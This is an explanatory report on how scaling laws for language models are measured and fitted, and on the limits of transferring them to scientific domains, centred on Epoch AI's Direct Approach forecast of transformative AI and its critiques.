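# The limits of forecasting AI capabilities in specialised domains with scaling laws measured elsewhere

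## What a scaling law is and what it takes to measure one

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's error to the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Researchers obtain one by training a series of models at different scales and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known laws describe language models trained on internet text. AI developers use them to plan expensive training runs. Forecasters have also used them to estimate when AI will be able to do scientific work, for which few or no comparable measurements exist. In this report, the source domain is the one in which a law was measured, and the target domain is the one to be forecast.

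### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Large models have many billions of parameters.

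The loss is the error that training reduces. For language models it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At a loss of 2.0 nats per token, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5 per cent. At 1.9 nats the figure is about 15 per cent, so small differences in loss are worth attention.

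Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived an approximation that is still commonly used. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this approximation with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within about 10 per cent.

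### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, proposed this form for the loss of a trained model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other five letters are fitted constants. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The paper identifies it with the entropy of natural text, which is never fully predictable because a writer can always choose another word. A/N^α is the penalty for a model's finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite number of tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss. The coefficients A and B set how large the penalties are to begin with, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Both shrink slowly, because halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters and halving the data penalty takes about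 twelve times as many tokens.

DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with roughly the same compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.052 and a data penalty of 0.251, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, for a loss of 1.94. Gopher's loss is higher because the model was too big for the amount of text it was trained on.

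### Kaplan and Hoffmann

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages linked on Reddit. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters, for instance, reduced the loss by about 5%. They recommended spending extra compute mostly on bigger models. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens.

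Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on most tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the 20-token rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

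A measured exponent can change considerably even when the domain stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both studied English-language web text and similar models. Kaplan's team estimated that optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann's team put the power near 0.5. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, reports that later researchers could reproduce both results by changing a few details of procedure, mainly how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rises and falls during training and which parameters count towards N.

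### How researchers fit a law

Researchers fit a scaling law to scaling data, which are measurements of performance at several scales. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They kept the text collection, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the general model design the same. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, and no run went through the whole collection more than once. They then used an optimisation program to search for the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the observed ones, with a penalty function that limits the influence of outliers.

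Errors in this last step can go unnoticed. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure, fitted the same formula again and got different constants. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the optimiser had stopped too early. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

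| Constant | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | size coefficient | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | size exponent | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| B | data coefficient | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| β | data exponent | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

For a model like Chinchilla, the original and refitted constants give nearly the same loss, 1.94 and 1.97. But about 0.25 nats of that loss is reducible under the original constants, and about 0.16 under the refitted ones. Estimates of how much the model could still improve therefore differ by more than a third, even though they come from the same experiments. The advice on allocating compute is more robust. The refit again implies about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and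 colleagues, 2025) found that this ratio hardly changed under three ways of counting the models' parameters that differed by up to 15 per cent.

A fitted law is specific to the conditions that the experimenters held constant. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the coefficients in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and the tokenizer, and so have no fundamental meaning. Many published laws also rest on much less evidence than Hoffmann's. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the papers that reported their number of data points used from 4 to several hundred per law, and most used fewer than 50. Only 13 of the 51 papers involved models above 2 billion parameters.

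### What the runs cost

Scaling-law studies range from thousands to millions of hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training). *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) describes a study of over 450 runs that needed an estimated 3,000 GPU hours, with no model larger than 1 billion parameters. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models for Farseer, a scaling law from the Chinese company StepFun and its university partners. This took roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $6 million at $2 an hour. They released everything, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls their 404 runs on a single training recipe the largest public dataset of its kind. So even for ordinary text, the public data for any one recipe amounts to a few hundred runs.

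Several groups are trying to reduce the cost of measuring a scaling law. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses each new run by how much it should reduce uncertainty at the large scale of interest. The method often comes close to the accuracy of the full set of runs for about 10 per cent of the cost. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 10 to 100 times with a related method. Such methods still require training models in the domain in question.

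### Extrapolation and transfer

Suppose a team trains models of up to 6 billion parameters on web text and fits a curve to their losses. If the team uses the curve to predict the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model on the same web text, it is extrapolating to a larger scale within the same domain. Using the curve to predict how well a model would learn protein sequences is transfer, which needs the further assumption that protein sequences behave like web text as models grow.

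An extrapolation is easy to check, though expensive, because the team can train the larger model. Farseer fitted its formula to models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, and its prediction for a 25.1-billion-parameter model came within 0.47 per cent of the measured loss. Across all its test points, the average error was 0.50 per cent, compared with 2.68 per cent for Hoffmann's formula.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, attributes the weakness of Hoffmann's formula to the way it adds the two penalties. Adding them implies that extra data help a small model exactly as much as a large one, which the measured losses contradict. On Meta's own grid of runs, the formula missed by 0.8 per cent on average inside the range of the fit, and by 5.2 per cent on runs beyond it in both size and data. When the researchers fitted the formula only to the runs that used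 the least compute, the error on those larger runs rose to 14.6 per cent. They then raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which the fit also determines. This reduced the 5.2 per cent error to 0.7 per cent and the 14.6 per cent error to 1.2 per cent.

At a loss of about 2 nats, an error of 5 per cent is 0.1 nats, which is 40 per cent of the reducible loss that the original constants give for Chinchilla. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law stays accurate beyond its data.

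Transfer lacks even this kind of check until someone runs experiments in the target domain. The standard errors in the table above cover noise in the fit but not a change of domain. When the Farseer team switched to a mixture of English and Chinese text, they trained new models on it and refitted the constants, and the shape of the formula carried over well. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a second web collection and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow about equally. They were checking how to divide compute, and did not report new values of E, A and B.

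### Two things "no data" can mean

When people say that a scientific field has no data for AI forecasting, they may mean either of two things. The field may lack training data, meaning text, sequences or experimental results for a model to learn from. Or it may lack scaling data, because nobody has trained models of several sizes on the material that exists and recorded how well they did. Producing training data may take years of laboratory work, while producing scaling data takes compute and researchers' time.

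A field can have scaling data even when its supply of training data is limited. Weather models learn from a historical record that no budget can lengthen. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) use hourly reconstructions of the global atmosphere from 1979 to 2016 for training, about 333,000 snapshots in all. Researchers have still produced scaling data for weather by training families of models on that record at several compute budgets. Other fields have a large archive but no scaling data, because nobody has paid for the series of runs.

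A shortage of training data makes scaling harder to measure. A small archive leaves little room to vary the dataset size, D, so the data exponent is hard to estimate precisely. Developers are also more likely to train on the same material many times, whereas Hoffmann's formula comes from runs that made at most one pass through their data.

### Three kinds of target domain

"AI for science" covers at least three situations, and each is missing something different.

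General language models do scientific tasks such as answering chemistry questions and summarising clinical trials. They learn mostly from broad collections of text, so a scaling law for text applies to their training loss. But the law does not relate that loss to the quality of their scientific answers, and a lower loss does not guarantee better answers. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher across a wide range of sources, yet scored lower on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

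Other models train only on scientific data, such as protein sequences, crystal structures or atmospheric measurements, and their loss is a different quantity. The weather models in the study by Kiefer and colleagues minimise the squared error of a six-hour forecast over 71 atmospheric variables. An irreducible loss of 1.69 nats per token has no meaning for these models, and measuring a scaling law for them requires separate training runs. Even then, the training loss may be the wrong thing to track, because a forecaster may need the weather ten days ahead, after errors have compounded over forty six-hour steps.

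An AI research agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools for tasks such as searching the literature, writing code and analysing results. It produces a finished piece of work, which may take hours or days and may succeed or fail as a whole. Measuring a scaling law for these agents would require their success rates on research projects, using models of several sizes with the same tools and time limit. The loss on a fixed collection of text is at best an indirect indicator of those success rates.

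## How the Direct Approach applied a law for internet text to scientific work

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI used Hoffmann's formula to estimate how much training compute would be enough for an AI system to do scientific research. Epoch calls their method the Direct Approach. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one piece at a time, basing each piece on the ones before it, as language models do with tokens. "Transformative" refers to AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, if widely used.

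The best-known earlier estimate was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which took its figures from biology. Its anchors included the computing capacity of the human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, the latter about 10^45 FLOP according to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Barnett and Besiroglu objected that the model's estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude and that it made no testable predictions about intermediate milestones. They wanted to start instead from the measured progress of language models.

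Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss in nats, but nobody knew what loss a model needs to do research. Human performance at predicting text doesn't settle this, because in both experiments described in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, people predicted web text worse than relatively small language models, which cannot do research. The required loss also can't be E, the irreducible loss, because the formula reaches E only with infinite compute. It had to be slightly above E, and the Direct Approach is a way of working out how far above.

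### Reading loss as evidence

A model's cross-entropy has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the true probabilities of the text and q is the model's. H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If Hoffmann and colleagues were right to identify E with this entropy, the reducible loss, L − E, is the KL divergence in nats per token.

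KL-divergence also measures evidence about whether a human or a model wrote a text. Suppose an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly, has to decide. For each token, the judge divides its probability under human writing by its probability under the model and takes the logarithm. A token that is twice as likely in human writing adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, in favour of a human author. Over a long human-written text, the average per token is the KL-divergence, so the smaller a model's reducible loss, the more text the judge has to read. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, states that minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising how long the model survives in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

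To turn this into a number of tokens, Barnett and Besiroglu used the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. The judge starts out undecided and reads until reaching a chosen level of confidence, say 90 per cent. That means odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence on one side. A judge who stops at 90 per cent is wrong one time in ten, so the average evidence for the right answer is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. By Wald's identity, this average equals the expected number of tokens times the average evidence per token. Therefore

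k ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

where k is the number of tokens that the ideal judge reads on average.

Wald's result applies to independent samples, such as repeated rolls of a die, but words are not independent. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore approximated language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout and one long sample is enough to reveal them. They acknowledged that real language has neither property, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the assumption respectable but wondered whether it fails for texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

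The formula also assumes that the judge's confidence is only just past the threshold when they stop. Sempere pointed out that this would be false for a model whose output is nearly perfect apart from rare, obvious mistakes, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. One such mistake can take a judge from doubt to near certainty.

Rare mistakes cause a further problem because of how k-performance is defined. It counts tokens that the model wrote, whereas training loss measures the evidence per token in human text. The average evidence per token is similar in both kinds of text if the model's probabilities are all slightly wrong. It can differ greatly if the model occasionally writes something that no human would, because such mistakes don't appear in human text.

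### The human judge

No real judge knows the exact probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a slowdown factor, s. They assumed that a human expert draws the same conclusions as the ideal judge but needs s times as much text:

k ≈ 1.76 × s / (L − E)

The Direct Approach describes such a judge in two ways. In the first, the expert gives every piece of evidence only 1/s of its proper weight. In the second, the expert notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence but weighs that part correctly. Someone looking at an image, for example, might spot a strange artefact but miss a telling difference in a single pixel. The Direct Approach argues that both descriptions lead to the same result on average.

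Sempere objected to the constant factor because judges could notice their own slowness and correct for it. A judge who gave evidence a fiftieth of its weight would be right almost every time they claimed 90 per cent confidence, and could soon learn to decide earlier. Sempere thought it more likely that people have an error rate, sometimes taking evidence for one side as evidence for the other.

A poorer judge makes the forecast more optimistic. When s is larger, a given model goes undetected for longer, so a model needs less compute to pass as a human expert.

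### A scientific paper as the target

The method's central assumption is that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as good at the task, since any weakness would reveal which work was the model's. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrated this with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's, the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end well before that.

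For scientific work, the Direct Approach used the length of a research paper. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later version that also forecasts dates, puts a typical paper at 5,600 tokens, based on an average of 8.4 pages, 500 words a page and three words to every four tokens. The reasoning is that if a model can write a whole paper before an expert can tell that a model wrote it, the model can do the thinking that the paper required. However, a finished paper may not capture the experiments and novelty behind it.

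Neither k nor s came from measurements. Epoch's staff gave their own estimates, and Barnett and Besiroglu averaged them.

| Input | 15th percentile | 85th percentile | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor, s | 9.85 | 289.05 | about 53 |
| Required k-performance, in tokens | 3,129 | 141,714 | about 21,000 |

The median of 21,000 tokens is nearly four times the length of a typical paper. Barnett and Besiroglu called the choice of k "extremely speculative" and thought it might be the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI wrote that the slowdown factor was perhaps the most subjective parameter, because no reliable data existed on how quickly trained judges can recognise model-written text.

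### A worked example

With Hoffmann's published constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge therefore needs 1.76 / 0.25, or about 7 tokens, to tell the model's writing from human text with 90 per cent confidence. A judge who is 50 times slower needs about 350 tokens, roughly the length of a short blog post.

Suppose a model can do scientific work only if the same slow judge needs 10,000 tokens to tell its text from a human's. The model's reducible loss must then fall to 1.76 × 50 / 10,000, or about 0.009 nats, which is 28 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

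If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power αβ/(α + β). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this exponent is about 0.154. Shrinking the reducible loss 28-fold then takes 28^(1/0.154), or about 2.6 billion, times as much compute. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the larger run would need roughly 2 × 10^33 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would also need about 50,000 times as much text as Chinchilla did.

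Because the exponent is small, modest changes in the inputs have very large effects on the compute estimate. Doubling the required length multiplies the estimate by about 90, and making the judge ten times slower divides it by about 3 million. A judge who must be 99 per cent sure, rather than 90 per cent, reads about 2.6 times as much text, so the same 10,000-token requirement takes about 450 times less compute. Barnett and Besiroglu described the relationship between compute and k-performance as linear, which is true on their chart because both axes are logarithmic.

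With both of Epoch's inputs at their medians, the same calculation gives about 10^35 FLOP. If the two inputs are independent, their spread alone produces an 80 per cent interval from about 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP. This interval spans 18 orders of magnitude, not much narrower than the range Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised in Bio Anchors. Part of their distribution fell below 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time, so they had to adjust it afterwards to reflect that transformative AI had not yet arrived.

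Barnett's own estimate was narrower because he used what people knew about Chinchilla to limit the slowdown factor, s. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can stay coherent for the length of a tweet, but not of a short blog post, would put s between 10 and 50. This kind of reasoning gave him a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a reasonable hard upper limit of 10^40 FLOP. Liu converted the result into money and concluded that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP.

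### How much depends on the fit

The example requires a reducible loss of 0.009 nats. Nobody knows E that precisely, even for the web text on which Hoffmann and colleagues measured it. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law and got a value that differs from theirs by about 14 times the required loss. The standard error of the refitted value, 0.03, is more than three times the required loss. The refit also left out five runs with unusually high losses, and E rose from 1.82 to 1.89 when the team included them.

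Suppose the refitted curve correctly predicts the loss of a huge future model, but the true entropy of text is 0.03 nats lower than the fitted E. Where the curve predicts a gap of 0.009 nats, the real gap is 0.039, so the slow judge needs about 2,300 tokens instead of 10,000. More compute would not help much, because the gap could never fall below 0.03 nats and the judge would always succeed within about 2,900 tokens.

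An error in this direction is quite plausible. Barnett conceded that a real family of models might never reach the entropy of English, for instance because each model can only consider a limited amount of text at once. E would then depend on both the models and the language. Sempere raised the related concern that E can only be estimated together with the other constants and so acts as one more free parameter.

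The choice of fit also changes the compute estimate directly. The table below keeps the target at 10,000 tokens and the slowdown factor at 50.

| Assumption | Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats) | Compute exponent | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's published constants | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, main refit | 0.16 | 0.18 | 6 × 10^30 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five runs included | 0.12 | 0.20 | 5 × 10^29 |
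| Exponent of 0.10, same starting loss | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2 × 10^38 |
| Exponent of 0.20, same starting loss | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 × 10^31 |
| Twice the starting loss, same exponent | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1 × 10^35 |

The first three rows use the same DeepMind training runs, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The main refit alone lowers the estimate by a factor of more than 200, partly because it puts Chinchilla's loss closer to the entropy of text and partly because its exponent is steeper.

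All of these figures are also extrapolations over many orders of magnitude, whereas Farseer's successful prediction extended its data only about fourfold in model size. At a loss of 2 nats, even Farseer's error of 0.47 per cent is 0.009 nats, which is as large as the entire gap in the example.

### Internet text in place of scientific papers

So far the calculation has treated scientific papers as if they were web text, though the method does not require this. Barnett and Besiroglu intended it for "empirically derived scaling laws for economically valuable tasks", and wrote that Hoffmann's law applies only to the model and dataset it was derived from. They had no law for scientific research, so they used the law for internet text.

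Readers raised the problem as soon as Barnett published a summary. One objected that random internet text and scientific papers have different losses and probably different scaling laws. Another suggested that whatever training data leads to human-level reasoning might scale differently from existing text. Barnett agreed, but said he had no scaling data for anything closer to science than the text in Hoffmann's paper and would love to add such data to the model. He considered the method more important than the numbers, and had added a forecast only after someone persuaded him that it would make the article more interesting. He thought the framework would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI.

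The last three rows of the table show how much a change of domain could alter the estimate. The exponent can change, for reasons the next section discusses. If it were 0.10 for scientific papers instead of 0.15, the estimated compute would rise about 100,000-fold. The starting loss can change too. Nobody has measured how far Chinchilla's loss is from the entropy of scientific prose, and if the distance were 0.5 nats instead of 0.25, the estimated compute would rise about 90-fold.

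Epoch AI later made some allowance for the difference between internet and scientific data. Its interactive model gives α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each, and Epoch describes the model's parameters as "highly speculative guesses" that take this difference into account. In the worked example, with the starting loss fixed, lowering both exponents by 0.05 gives about 10^35 FLOP and raising both gives about 10^32. The 0.05 is not based on any measurements from science. The model also understates the uncertainty in other parameters. It gives the coefficient B a mean of 411 and a standard deviation of only 25, although Besiroglu and colleagues found a value about five times as high, with a standard error about 50 times as large. Errors in B and β partly offset each other, so their effects cannot simply be added. Epoch AI also lists A as 306, where Hoffmann's paper has 406.4. Using the listed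 value would reduce the compute estimate by a little more than half, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The limited amount of scientific text is another obstacle. Epoch's figure for the length of a paper comes from Fire and Guestrin's study of about 120 million papers. At 5,600 tokens each, these papers would total about 0.7 trillion tokens, half of Chinchilla's training set. If papers followed Hoffmann's law for web text, a model of any size trained once on each paper would still have a data penalty of 0.20 nats. With the refitted constants, the penalty would be about 0.10 nats. Both penalties are more than ten times the 0.009 nats in the example.

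Most of the training text would therefore have to come from elsewhere, but the loss in Hoffmann's formula is an average over the whole collection. One of Barnett's readers noted that developers may already have used all the papers they can get, and that adding text that has little to do with science could keep lowering the average loss without improving scientific ability. A forecaster would need to know how the loss on papers alone changes with the amount of other training text.

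### Is the result an upper bound?

Barnett and Besiroglu present their figure as an upper bound on the compute required. They argue that a model can be competent without passing for a human expert, although any model that does pass must be competent. Strong Go programs, for example, play in ways that people easily recognise as artificial. Building a system that does good science may take much less compute than building one that imitates scientists so well that no expert notices over thousands of tokens, in which case the true requirement is lower than the estimate.

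This argument is good but limited, and later developments give it some support. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective notes a jump in AI performance around 2024, when developers began having trained models use more compute on each problem. The Direct Approach counts only training compute, so it leaves out this source of improvement.

But the argument concerns only the gap between imitation and competence, and it assumes that the estimate of the compute needed for imitation is right. If the exponent for scientific papers is really 0.10, imitating scientists takes 2 × 10^38 FLOP, so the 2 × 10^33 from the text law is not an upper bound on imitation. It might still be an upper bound on competence, if a more efficient route to competence exists that needs less than 2 × 10^33 FLOP. The calculation gives no reason to expect this, though, because it doesn't estimate how much compute such a route would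 save. Relying on the bound means assuming that the savings are larger than any error from using the wrong law, and nobody has measured either.

Sempere described the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and wanted the assumptions set out more clearly. The forecast assumes that scaling laws continue to hold and that the approximations introduce little error. For scientific work, it also assumes that papers scale like web text.

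Epoch AI calls the bound "soft", and in July 2023 it adjusted the interactive model to reflect this. It judged that the bound was unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, provided that models of the present kind remain dominant. It therefore moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, shrinking the distance from that value on a logarithmic scale to five-sevenths of its original size. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32, a reduction of roughly 700-fold. This correction can only lower the estimate. The model allows for the possibility that science scales worse than web text only through the spread in the exponents, which is symmetrical.

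### From compute to dates

The interactive model converts a compute requirement into a date much as Bio Anchors did. It projects spending on AI training, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms, then finds the year in which the available compute first exceeds the requirement. In its last version, the median year for transformative AI is 2029, with a probability of 57 per cent by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050.

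Rates of algorithmic progress can also transfer poorly from one domain to another, as they did in Bio Anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's report and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson forecast that effective compute, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30 per cent a year when the true figure was closer to 200 per cent. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, then lowered the rate because progress towards transformative AI might be slower than on a narrow, well-defined task. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still room for improvement, than on the easy one in that study.

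Epoch AI also took its rate of progress from computer vision and multiplied it by a "domain transfer" factor from an internal poll. The factor's median is about 0.66, so Epoch's staff, like Cotra, expected slower progress outside vision.

Commentators disagree about how much of Bio Anchors this explains. Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's model was sound, but that one bad parameter threw its forecast off by about 20 years. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much compute is needed, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The Direct Approach was an attempt to improve that estimate.

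The dates also depend on who supplies the other inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch's figures with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. An earlier version of the model had a median of 2036. Inputs from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, moved it to 2065, and inputs from subject experts moved it to 2052. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75 per cent when asked directly. For the experts, the figures were 65 and 16 per cent. Most of these forecasters evidently disagreed with the probabilities the model produced from their own inputs, though this does not show whose probabilities were more accurate.

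### Tests of the method

Barnett and Besiroglu claimed that one advantage of their approach over Bio Anchors is that experiments can test it. They proposed two kinds of experiment, one of which would measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a human or a model had written it. They would have plenty of practice and earn rewards for speed and accurate confidence. Researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers read with the number an ideal judge would need, calculated from the KL-divergence. Repeating this with different models and texts would show whether the slowdown factor is constant, as the method assumes.

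The other proposal was to test the method on problems that AI has already solved. Researchers could calculate how much compute it predicts for human-level play at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and compare this with how much successful programs used. Each game would need its own scaling law for imitating human moves. The test would at least show how the method performs with a law from the right domain.

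There appears to be no published run of either experiment. The closest recent work is a simpler study, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on news texts, some written by people and some by six language models. The participants could not reliably tell which were which. The study cannot supply a slowdown factor, because that requires knowing how much text each judge reads before reaching a set level of confidence, and how quickly an ideal judge would decide about the same model. It does show how much depends on the choice of judge. These participants would need an enormous slowdown factor, and the Direct Approach would rate a model as competent at journalism simply because they could not spot its mistakes. For scientific papers, the judges would have to be specialists with the time and tools to check the work.

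## What can change when the training data change

A forecaster who applies Hoffmann's law, which was fitted to web text, to another domain assumes that its exponents, coefficients and irreducible loss stay the same. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of new data, which many sciences lack. Theorists disagree about whether the exponents depend on the data, but much less about whether the coefficients and the irreducible loss do. Nobody can yet calculate the coefficients or the irreducible loss for a new domain.

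### Early theories of the exponent

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) links the exponent to the number of independent ways the data vary, called the intrinsic dimension, d. A photograph may have a million pixels, but far fewer features matter for recognising what is in it. In the paper's theory, a model with N parameters divides the range of possible inputs into about N regions and fits a simple approximation in each. If each region has width r, then N = r^(−d). A straight-line approximation has an error of about r², and squaring that error gives a loss of about r⁴. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d), so the size exponent is 4/d. Halving the loss takes eight times as many parameters when the data have 12 dimensions, and nearly 10,000 times as many when they have 53.

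The theory worked well when small networks learned to imitate another network whose number of inputs the researchers controlled, but less well for language. It predicts a size exponent of *at least* 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.076, which would equal 4/d at about 53 dimensions, whereas Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 inside GPT-type models. These results are consistent with the theory because 4/d is only a minimum, but at 90 dimensions that minimum is 0.044, which is too loose for a forecast. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions, even further from 90. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) later derived 2/d instead of 4/d for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

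Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that the exponent doesn't always depend on the data. If a model of fixed size gets more data, the error due to random sampling eventually shrinks as 1/D, where D is the amount of data, whatever the data are. The exponent does depend on the data when a large model is short of data or a small one has plenty. In tests on image classifiers, switching datasets or adding noise changed the exponent strongly, while merging the categories into broader ones did not. At least for images, the exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images themselves than on how broadly they are categorised.

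In another family of theories, a model learns many separate skills, the most common first. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so does the loss. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derived both accounts from one description of the data, in which points form clusters. Clusters that join up have an intrinsic dimension, and clusters that stay apart act as separate skills. With separate skills, a size exponent of α implies a data exponent of α/(1 + α). Hoffmann's size exponent of 0.34 would give a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues would give 0.26, but their estimate of the data exponent was 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02.

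### Predicting the exponent from statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two properties of a text collection, without fitting anything to the scaling curve.

One property is how much extra context helps. The next word is easier to guess from the previous ten words than from the previous two, but each additional word helps less than the last. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that as the number of previous tokens, n, grows, the uncertainty about the next token falls towards a final value, and the remaining gap shrinks as n^(−γ). The other property is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For tokens n places apart, it shrinks roughly as n^(−β). This β is different from the data exponent in Hoffmann's formula.

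A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the training data reveal a correlation at that distance. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P, which hide any weaker real ones. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest usable distance:

n* = P^(1/(2β))

The remaining reducible loss arises mostly because the model cannot use context further back than n*, so it is proportional to (n*)^(−γ). Substituting the formula for n* makes it proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)), which gives a data exponent of γ/(2β).

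This assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on one collection, for distances of up to 12 tokens, and it held.

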